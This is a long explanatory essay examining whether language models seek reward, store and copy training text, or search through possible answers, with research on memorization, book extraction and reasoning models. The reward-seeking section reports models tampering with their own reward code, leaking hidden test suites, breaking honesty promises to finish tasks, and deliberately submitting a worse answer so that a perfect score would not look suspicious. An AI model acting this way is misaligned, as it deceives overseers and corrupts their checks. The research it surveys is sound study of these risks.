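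An earlier reinforcement learning experiment, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), illustrates the same point on a small scale. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. In training the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same score as going for the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent kept running right.

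Training differs from evolution in ways that may tie a model's behavior to the reward more closely than evolution tied human behavior to fitness. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights the model computes with. Gradient descent also calculates a direction of improvement for every weight, while mutations are random.

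Evolution shows that a system's goals can differ from what the selection process favored, but we can't infer from it how often this will happen in language models. Our ancestors could not have pursued genetic fitness because nobody had the concept, whereas a language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

Some writers prefer to compare reinforcement learning to dog breeding, where the trainer breeds from the dogs that sit instead of rewarding them with biscuits. This comparison makes it clear that nobody gives the model anything. But breeding works on a population, while training changes one network a little at a time, which is more like how a biscuit changes a single dog's brain.

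### Turner's argument and the replies

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents.

Suppose someone trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. While the robot is picking up trash, its computations are about trash, so each press strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it should now want to press it. An agent that cared about clearing trash would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually make it care about buttons.

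Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training equally favors agents that seek reward, the goal, or red objects. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, but they assume that the agent explores enough to discover every source of reward. Turner notes that if such theorems applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for a very rewarding drug simply because it existed there.

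Other researchers replied, with some justification, that theorists already knew this. In a footnote, Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with observing that a system optimized by a reward need not be optimizing for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives separate names to the objective used in training and any objective the trained system has. On this view, calling reward an "objective" is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it acts only by strengthening computations. Turner answers that people who know the mechanism still forget it when they reason about what powerful optimization will select.

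Turner has been less fair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, whom he accused of treating reward optimization as true by definition in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). The essay denies that training hard on an exact loss function creates an inner representation of that function which the system then pursues, and it too cites human evolution. Where it discusses reward signals, it argues that a system would be dangerous even if it did come to want a high signal. Whether or not that argument is right, it doesn't assume that systems optimize reward by definition.

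Turner's essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that reward is not by definition a model's goal, which follows from how the weight update works. The second is a forecast that reward will not become the main goal. The essay describes the view behind this forecast as weakly held, and says that Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

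One of Turner's original arguments against treating reward as the model's goal was that an agent learns about reward too late, after training has already built its values around other things. Turner withdrew this argument in December 2025 because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, though still unlikely to arise unless developers push for it.

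### Reward hacking and reward tampering

By then many people thought that events had refuted the essay, because models were visibly cheating on tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Turner argues that the term covers two different things. The first, which accounts for most reported cases, is satisfying the letter of a task, for instance by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The second, reward tampering, is altering the mechanism that calculates the score. A model that hard-codes answers has learned to do something that earned reward, as expected from how training updates the weights, but it might not have reward itself as a goal.

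Tampering would be stronger evidence, but it has been rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to edit the code for its own reward. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for the forecast. Others can reply that the researchers never trained the model on that last step, so even a few cases show that smaller forms of cheating can generalize to larger ones.

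Cheating has since become more elaborate. Højmark and colleagues report several cases from 2026. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a secret test suite. Anthropic documented another case, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

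The second model was clearly reasoning about whoever might check its work. But it gave up some of its score, which a simple score maximizer would not do unless it expected to lose more by being caught. A chain of thought that mentions reward is also ambiguous. A model may write that it should do something "to get a higher reward" because it wants reward, because it wants to do the task well and treats the score as a sign of success, or because training has made such sentences common.

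### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to avoid this ambiguity. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model seeks reward, changing those beliefs should change its behavior.

The team continued training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to loops written in a certain way. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards works badly, because capable models often recognize such a prompt as a test.

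Preliminary experiments revealed a further problem. A model that wants to please users might learn that the grader likes something, infer that users probably like it too, and do it for their sake. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

They therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If R(G_f, D_not-f) is how often the first copy uses f, and R(G_not-f, D_f) is how often the second does, the measure is

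Δ = logit R(G_f, D_not-f) − logit R(G_not-f, D_f)

where logit r = log(r / (1 − r)). The logit keeps differences visible when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the team trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks the method picked out the right authority for each.

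They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. When the grader's preference on coding style conflicted with another authority's, later checkpoints followed the grader's more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 evaluations. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over training.

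In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 logits. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task had little effect. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect and made the model mostly honest, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task done. This comes closer to Turner's definition than ordinary reward hacking does, because the model gave up on the task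 when it believed the grader would prefer that.

This falls short of showing that o3 wanted reward. By design, the definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that value it as a means to something else. It would also include a model that treats the grader as the best authority on what a good answer is. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, and they can't rule out that the documents made one authority more persuasive for unrelated reasons. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

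vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and both results can be correct, since the models were trained differently. But it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically adds reward-seeking.

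Evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. A model does not have to represent its grader to learn from a score, but at least one current model does, and the representation helps it score well.

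### When training would favor reward-seeking

If reward-seeking is neither guaranteed nor impossible, the next question is what makes it more likely. Several groups now study this with mathematics from evolutionary biology, which they use to track how common a behavior is among a model's outputs. The comparison with evolution therefore no longer depends on a neural network resembling an organism.

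The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple version for GRPO. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage A, then each batch of training increases the behavior's log-weight by

Δθ = κη × π × A

where κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. With the same advantage, a behavior that starts in 10% of attempts gets ten times the push of one that starts in 1%. A behavior that never occurs gets no push at all, however well it would have scored. This is why it matters so much that language models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner's robot never had a thought about the button for training to strengthen, but a pretrained model may reason about graders in some small fraction of its attempts from the first day. The report found that this combination of starting frequency and advantage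 predicted how behaviors changed better than starting frequency alone.

A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes under selection. In one simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, the reward depended only on an action's quality. A second trait, which the reward function ignored, became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Thinking about the grader could spread the same way if it tends to accompany good answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring such pressures. Its stated purpose is to let people test the verbal arguments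 that have dominated the debate.

One of those arguments is that variety in training favors reward-seeking. A model trained on a single task can do well with habits that suit that task, and in the extreme case it could memorize a table of good actions without any concept of reward. Those habits are of little use on the next task, whereas working out what the grader will reward may help on all of them. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model in which every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach improves with use. In it, as the number of different tasks grows, reward-seeking can become the dominant approach even if it was very rare at the start.

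The result depends on two assumptions: that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The second is doubtful. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of checking one's work and reading instructions carefully, so varied training might just produce a model that is good at many things. The essay presents its prediction as a hypothesis and proposes experiments on small models to test it.

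Reward is also not the only thing that a well-scoring model might pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would all do well in training. A model might want a high reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. It might care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less:

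G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

Language models are usually trained with a discount factor (γ) of 1 and a single reward at the end of each episode. The return on every action then equals the reward for the episode, so a model that wants high returns on its actions behaves the same as one that wants a high reward for the episode. A model might instead want influence over how it behaves after release, and would give up some reward to keep it. Or it might have several narrower drives that are not about reward but together earn a high score.

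Redwood Research suggests separating some of these motives with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept if it believed the developers, while one that wanted influence after release would have a reason to decline. Which motive a model had would affect how dangerous it was, but Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce any of them in a pure form.

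## The claim that a model looks up or copies stored text

Another common deflationary claim is that a language model stores its training text and answers by finding the right piece or pasting several together. Some people picture a giant lookup table with a prepared response to every input, and others picture a database of web pages and books. Authors who sue AI companies often describe a machine that stores copies of their works and recombines them into collages. The companies reply that a model contains only "statistical correlations". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested both descriptions in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and found that each fits some books but not others.

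### Counting the entries

A lookup table pairs each possible input with a stored output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of just 20 tokens is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94

A model with a trillion weights would have to fit about 10^82 entries into each weight.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, but a table of only the sensible ones would still be too large for all but very short inputs. If ten tokens on average make sense at each position, there are 10^20 sensible sequences of 20 tokens, or a hundred million per weight. With only three sensible tokens per position, there are about 3.5 billion, which would fit, but 20 tokens is a very short input. At 100 tokens, three choices per position give about 5 × 10^47 sequences, and some current models accept a million tokens.

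A model gives next-token probabilities for any of these inputs, so it must calculate them. The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that one can still rigorously relate a model's behavior to a lookup table with random outputs. Similarly, someone could in principle write all of a pocket calculator's answers in a table, but the calculator contains no such table.

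This argument does not apply to the database version of the claim, because a database needs entries only for what someone has put in it. But a database keeps each record in a definite place, where an operator can read, correct or delete it. Lemley and Cooper point out that even a model's builders typically don't know which information it retains or where. A database search for a missing record returns nothing, whereas a model produces probabilities whether or not its training text covered the subject.

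A model has room to store many particular passages, even though there are too many possible sentences to store them all. A few thousand novels would take up very little of that room.

### The blurry JPEG

The best-known version of the compressed-copy idea is Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, which The New Yorker published in February 2023. JPEG is a file format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail. Engineers call this lossy compression, as opposed to lossless compression, which lets a computer restore the original exactly.

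Chiang begins with a photocopier that altered a German construction company's floor plan in 2013. Three rooms had different areas, but the copy gave all three as 14.13 square meters. The copier's compression software had stored one label and reused it for all three rooms because the labels looked alike. The copy was legible but wrong, and Chiang suggests that chatbots' fluent falsehoods arise in a similar way, when a model fills a gap with something plausible.

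Chiang argues nearly the opposite of the claim that models copy text, though some people cite his essay to support it. He writes that anyone who looks for the exact original will find only an approximation. He also denies that GPT-3 had simply memorized its arithmetic, since few web pages contain any given three-digit sum. He notes that the best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He concluded that GPT-3 had not done this, because it did much worse on longer numbers. Lin lists the "blurry JPEG" among several phrases that began as limited analogies and turned into general accounts of what models are.

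If anything, the blurry JPEG analogy understates how much models copy, because they retain some passages word for word. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann amended it to say that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry".

A language model's predictions can be used to compress its training text, but recovering the text would require both the model and the compressed file. If the compressed file needed two bits per token on average, it would fill almost four terabytes for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 8B. Developers never make this file and release only the model, which corresponds to the decompression program.

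Specifying a memorized passage takes very few bits beyond the model itself. At two bits per token, an ordinary passage of 50 tokens takes 100 bits, which means that the model has one chance in 2^100, or about 10^30, of producing it. If the model has one chance in a thousand of producing a passage, specifying it takes only about ten bits, and if it has one chance in two, only one bit. Copying is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the probability that the model produces the passage.

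### How much fits in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the total storage capacity of small models. They count a model as holding information about a text if the text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model's help, which is a broader definition than word-for-word memorization. With ordinary text, it would be hard to tell what a model had stored from what it could work out, so they trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn.

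Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a sequence could be encoded in only 4 bits using a trained model, the model had stored the other 700. The team added up these savings across the dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can store about 5,000 such sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the capacity by only about 9%.

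At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so the model cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text. But a model with 70 billion weights could hold 252 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits uncompressed, so the model could hold more than 100,000 books of that length if it stored nothing else.

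Other experiments have produced estimates lower than 3.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from invented facts instead of random tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also used random data, but with its own design, and found about 0.8 bits. Lemley and Cooper warn that the 3.6-bit experiment used small models under conditions very different from those of commercial training, and that press coverage made its result sound universal. Even at 0.8 bits, the larger model would have room for about 25,000 books the size of *Gatsby*, but capacity alone doesn't show whether it contains a particular book.

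### Which passages models have memorized

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers are known to have used. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular works, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce 50 tokens exactly, and they counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%.

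Coincidence alone produces probabilities far below that threshold, even though it sounds low. As a check, the team tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 1 in 10^15.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* differs just as sharply from *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The table gives the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

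| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. The researchers also generated all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. The result was a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same with *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different monologue in a similar voice. It did name the hero, James Stark, so it had retained some information about the book but not its wording.

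Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*, but some fall in between. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Larger models generally memorize more, and so do newer versions of Llama. Models also memorize more of the text that is repeated in their training data, which helps explain why they memorize so much of famous books and much-quoted passages. Researchers cannot yet predict in general which texts a model will memorize.

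All these figures are lower bounds. A more sensitive version of the test raised the measured share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

Morris and colleagues argue that reproducing a text does not prove that a model memorized it. For example, a model that correctly writes out 2^100 may have calculated it. When they trained small models on enough text, with all duplicates removed, the models reproduced passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen. This is a good reason to doubt that a short match shows memorization. The objection is much weaker when a model reproduces a 304-page novel, or when applied to a test that found no comparable reproduction of books the models could not have seen.

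Commercial products have safeguards that public weights lack, but these don't remove what the model has memorized. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered up to 95.8% of a book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and one attempt recovered 4.0%. These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because the team used different settings for each model and all four models are now old.

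The researchers were trying to extract books, and ordinary requests can give a very different result. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers on language technology, had GPT models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. Yet apart from the abstracts, the longest runs of words the new papers shared with the originals were entries in standard reference lists.

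The view that a model's output is a collage of stored text is therefore accurate for some output but not most. Courts have disagreed about when storage in the weights amounts to a legal copy, but researchers can measure whether a given model can reproduce a given passage, and how often.

### Learning a rule after memorizing examples

Chiang's remark about the calculator raises the question of whether training ever finds the rule behind the examples. Researchers have watched this happen in at least one simple case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got nearly all the training pairs right but failed on the others, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, its accuracy on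 the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

The team worked out how the final network did it. It placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and turned addition into rotation with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets the size of each step around the circle. A table of the training pairs has no answer for the other 70%, whereas this calculation works for all of them.

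Morris and colleagues found a related pattern in ordinary text. Their models began to improve on new text only once the training set was too big for them to memorize. One theory is that a model that can't store every example has to share information between them, and so learns what they have in common. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the outcome as a race between memorizing and generalizing.

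A network can also use a small table as one step in a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work as a lookup table for the last digits of sums. One was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and also when it predicted a journal's publication year from the volume number. Such a table needs only 100 entries, but it helps with sums of any size.

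### Which documents influence an answer

Another way to tell copying from generalization is to find which training documents an answer depends on. Retraining a model without each document in turn would show this exactly, but would take too much computation to be feasible. Influence functions estimate it by calculating how the log-probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 50 billion weights and found that larger models relied on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer.

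A year later, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how models answer factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 questions of each kind to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For every question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

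| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function and a textbook exercise with the formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

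For 13 of the 20 arithmetic reasoning questions, the sample contained documents with answers to individual steps, but those documents did not rank in the top 500. Even the factual results are not quite what a database would give. Some influential documents stated the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so the model was not copying their sentences.

The 5 million documents were only a small part of the training data, so the study might have missed rare documents with the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they can't rule it out. The study also left out post-training and covered only a few kinds of school mathematics. It doesn't show that models never retrieve an answer when they appear to reason. A model can memorize the solution to a test question that appears often enough in its training data. The same model can recall one answer and work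 out another, and a correct answer alone may not show which it did.

### When the product does look things up

Many of the systems people use can search, and comparing those systems to a database is partly accurate. After a web search, the model generates its answer from the question and the text of the retrieved pages.

Companies often do the same with their own files. The software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the context. The collection of chunks is a real database, so someone can update a price list or delete a contract, and the next answer can reflect the change without retraining the model.

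Good retrieval can make a system very accurate. Lin cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers. On a test about the research literature, its precision was 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for doctoral-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

A model that uses retrieval still writes its answer token by token and can misread or misquote the page it retrieved, so retrieval doesn't turn the model into a database. Lin also cites research in which users confused generating text with searching for it. The confusion is understandable, because an answer that draws on a web page can look just like one that draws only on the weights. This similarity also complicates any test for copying. If a chatbot with web access quotes a newspaper article word for word, the text may have come from the weights or from a page it just opened. Conversely,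 a filter may block a passage that the model has memorized, so the absence of copying in a product's answers does not show that the weights contain no copy.

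## The claim that a model searches through possible answers

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that one account of how it worked reminded him of a brute-force chess computer. Such a program examines a huge number of possible moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move. People can easily imagine a chatbot doing the same, going through possible answers while "thinking" is on the screen and then showing the best one.

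Some products do work roughly by searching through possible answers, but a language model on its own does not. Its chain of thought is a single text, however long it is.

### Four ways to answer one puzzle

A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare defines search in the usual way, as software using an unchanged model to look through a space of possibilities for the best one. Search requires several candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule for choosing. Ordinary sampling produces one candidate and has no evaluator.

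Suppose a model has to combine 2, 3 and 4 to make 14. It starts with 2 + 3 = 5 in 60% of attempts and with 3 × 4 = 12 in the other 40%. From 5, it continues to 5 × 4 = 20 in 90% of cases and to 5 + 4 = 9 in 10%. From 12, it continues to 12 × 2 = 24 in 75% of cases and to 12 + 2 = 14 in 25%. Its final answer is 20 in 54% of attempts, 24 in 30%, 14 in 10% and 9 in 6%.

A single sample is right 10% of the time. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say two, extends both, and again keeps the two most probable. This is a real search, but its evaluator is the model's own probability, so it returns 20. Best-of-n draws n complete answers and uses a separate evaluator to pick one. Tree search also evaluates partial answers. If its evaluator rejected the branch with 5 and 4, which cannot make 14, all further attempts would continue from 12, where each has a 25% chance of being right.

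| Method | What decides | Chance of answering 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | A random draw at each step | 10% |
| Beam search keeping two texts | The model's own probabilities | 0% |
| Best of 20 | A checker for finished answers | 88% |
| Tree search with 8 continuations from 12 | An evaluator for the first step, then the checker | 90% |

Tree search needs fewer attempts here only because the evaluator rated the first step correctly. If the evaluator had rated 5 higher, no continuation would have reached 14.

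### What repeated attempts can achieve

The 88% comes from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. On average, only two of the 20 attempts are right, and without a checker nobody knows which ones. Taking the most common answer wouldn't help in this puzzle, because the most common answer, 20, is wrong, and more attempts would only make it more likely to be chosen.

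*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and how often a correct answer could then be selected. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250, with the projects' own tests used to check the fixes. On school competition mathematics, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

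The coverage figures for mathematics probably overstate the models' ability, because the check covered only the final answer and a model can easily guess right by luck in 10,000 attempts. A model with only 160 million weights reached 57% coverage on the same kind of problem, up from 0.27% with one attempt.

Putting a benchmark average into the formula is also a mistake. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug on each attempt, 250 attempts would fix practically all of them, but 44% remained unfixed. Some bugs are easy for the model and others are close to impossible, and more attempts do little for the hard ones.

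### Q* and o1

The idea that OpenAI's models search when they answer goes back to November 2023, when Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to the report, Q* could solve some math problems at the level of grade-school students, given vast computing resources. Reuters also described a letter in which OpenAI staff warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity, but it had not been able to see the letter. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* noted that later reporting did not connect the project to the board's firing of Sam Altman that month.

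That left little information about Q* besides its name. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that Q is a standard symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of an action and A* is a classic search algorithm. In "The Q* hypothesis", Lambert (2023) guessed that OpenAI was having a model branch into a tree of reasoning steps while a second model scored each step. Even in this guess, the tree mainly produced training material, so it did not follow that a finished model would build a tree for each user's question.

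When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its charts showed accuracy rising with the computation spent on answering, which looked like evidence of search. Lambert at first thought that o1 generated alternatives for each reasoning step and used a verifier to choose among them. By December he had changed his mind, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues that the same kind of chart could come from sampling many ordinary answers and sorting them by length. Any search took place in training, in the loose sense that reinforcement learning tries many outputs and reinforces those that score well. A reader added that OpenAI had explicitly called o1 a model, not a system.

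The argument started again two weeks later with o3. OpenAI's previous models had done poorly on ARC-AGI, François Chollet's test of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. But o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet suggested that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, perhaps much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, with an evaluator model as a guide. He clearly labeled this passage, the one that reminded Willison of chess, as speculation.

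The same day, OpenAI's Nat McAleese described o1 as "'just' a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" and said o3 came from scaling up that training. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in *o3 oh my*.

Chollet's main evidence was that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, more than any model could write in one chain of thought. But Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed out that, according to Chollet's post, o3 had made 6 attempts per puzzle in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute one. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, the low-compute setting used 33.5 million tokens and the high-compute one 5.7 billion. Dividing by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, which is a plausible length for one chain of thought. (The totals for the 400 public puzzles give less consistent figures of about 46,000 and 23,000.) Lambert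 concluded that o3 had written separate answers and taken the most common one, and that only hearsay supported tree search.

We can't tell from the token counts what happened within each attempt, and OpenAI never published the full method, but the simpler explanation accounts for the cost and is consistent with what OpenAI's staff said. Chollet was right that the 87.5% came from more than one pass through a model. Software had to collect 1,024 answers and choose among them, although counting votes is a very limited form of evaluation. The test is also weak evidence about the o3 that people later used, because OpenAI confirmed that it released a different version in April 2025.

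### DeepSeek's failed tree search

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model and described how it had trained the model, including what hadn't worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, which repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, estimates how good the result is, and uses that to update the estimates for earlier steps. DeepSeek had its model divide answers into marked reasoning steps, searched over the steps using a "value model" that judged unfinished answers, trained both models on the results, and repeated the cycle.

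A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, whereas a text can continue in vastly more ways. DeepSeek capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was a bigger problem. It guided every step, so its mistakes affected everything after them, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that scored partial reasoning well enough for the cycle to keep improving. The puzzle above carries the same risk, since an evaluator that scores 5 higher ruins the search.

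GRPO, the much simpler reinforcement learning method described earlier, worked. The model generated 16 answers per question, and a program checked the final results. The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, had no human examples of reasoning to train on after pretraining. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's result shows that a model can behave like o1 without tree search, but not that OpenAI built o1 that way. DeepSeek also warned against drawing broad conclusions from its failure with tree search, and wrote that the method can improve answers when a good value model already exists. Other researchers have kept working on it, and *DeepSearch* (2025) brings Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning.

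### Trying and backtracking in text

The claim that reasoning models search has a real basis. Working on an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squared both sides, expanded the result, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. Nobody had shown it how to do this. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, OpenAI researchers also discussed backtracking in o1's chains of thought. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this "implicit search", which o1 learned through reinforcement learning without an explicit search algorithm.

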